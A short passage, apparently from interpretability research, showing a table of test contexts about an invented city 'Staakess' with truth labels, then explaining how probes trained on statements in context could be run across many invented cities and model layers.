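|---|---|---|---|
| None | *neither* | *neither* | *neither* |
| Staakess is Latvia's third-largest city. | *true* | *neither* | *true* |
| Staakess is in Peru, not in Latvia. | *false* | *neither* | *true* |
| A library catalog lists books about Staakess and Latvia. | *neither* | *neither* | *true* |
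| Tallinn is in Estonia. | *neither* | *neither* | *neither* |

The library catalog and the denial are the most informative cases because they mention both names without supporting the statement. This test doesn't require training the model further, so a researcher could run it on hundreds of invented cities and many layers. They would still have to train the probe on some statements in context, using other cities and wordings, because probes trained on isolated statements react strongly to irrelevant text.
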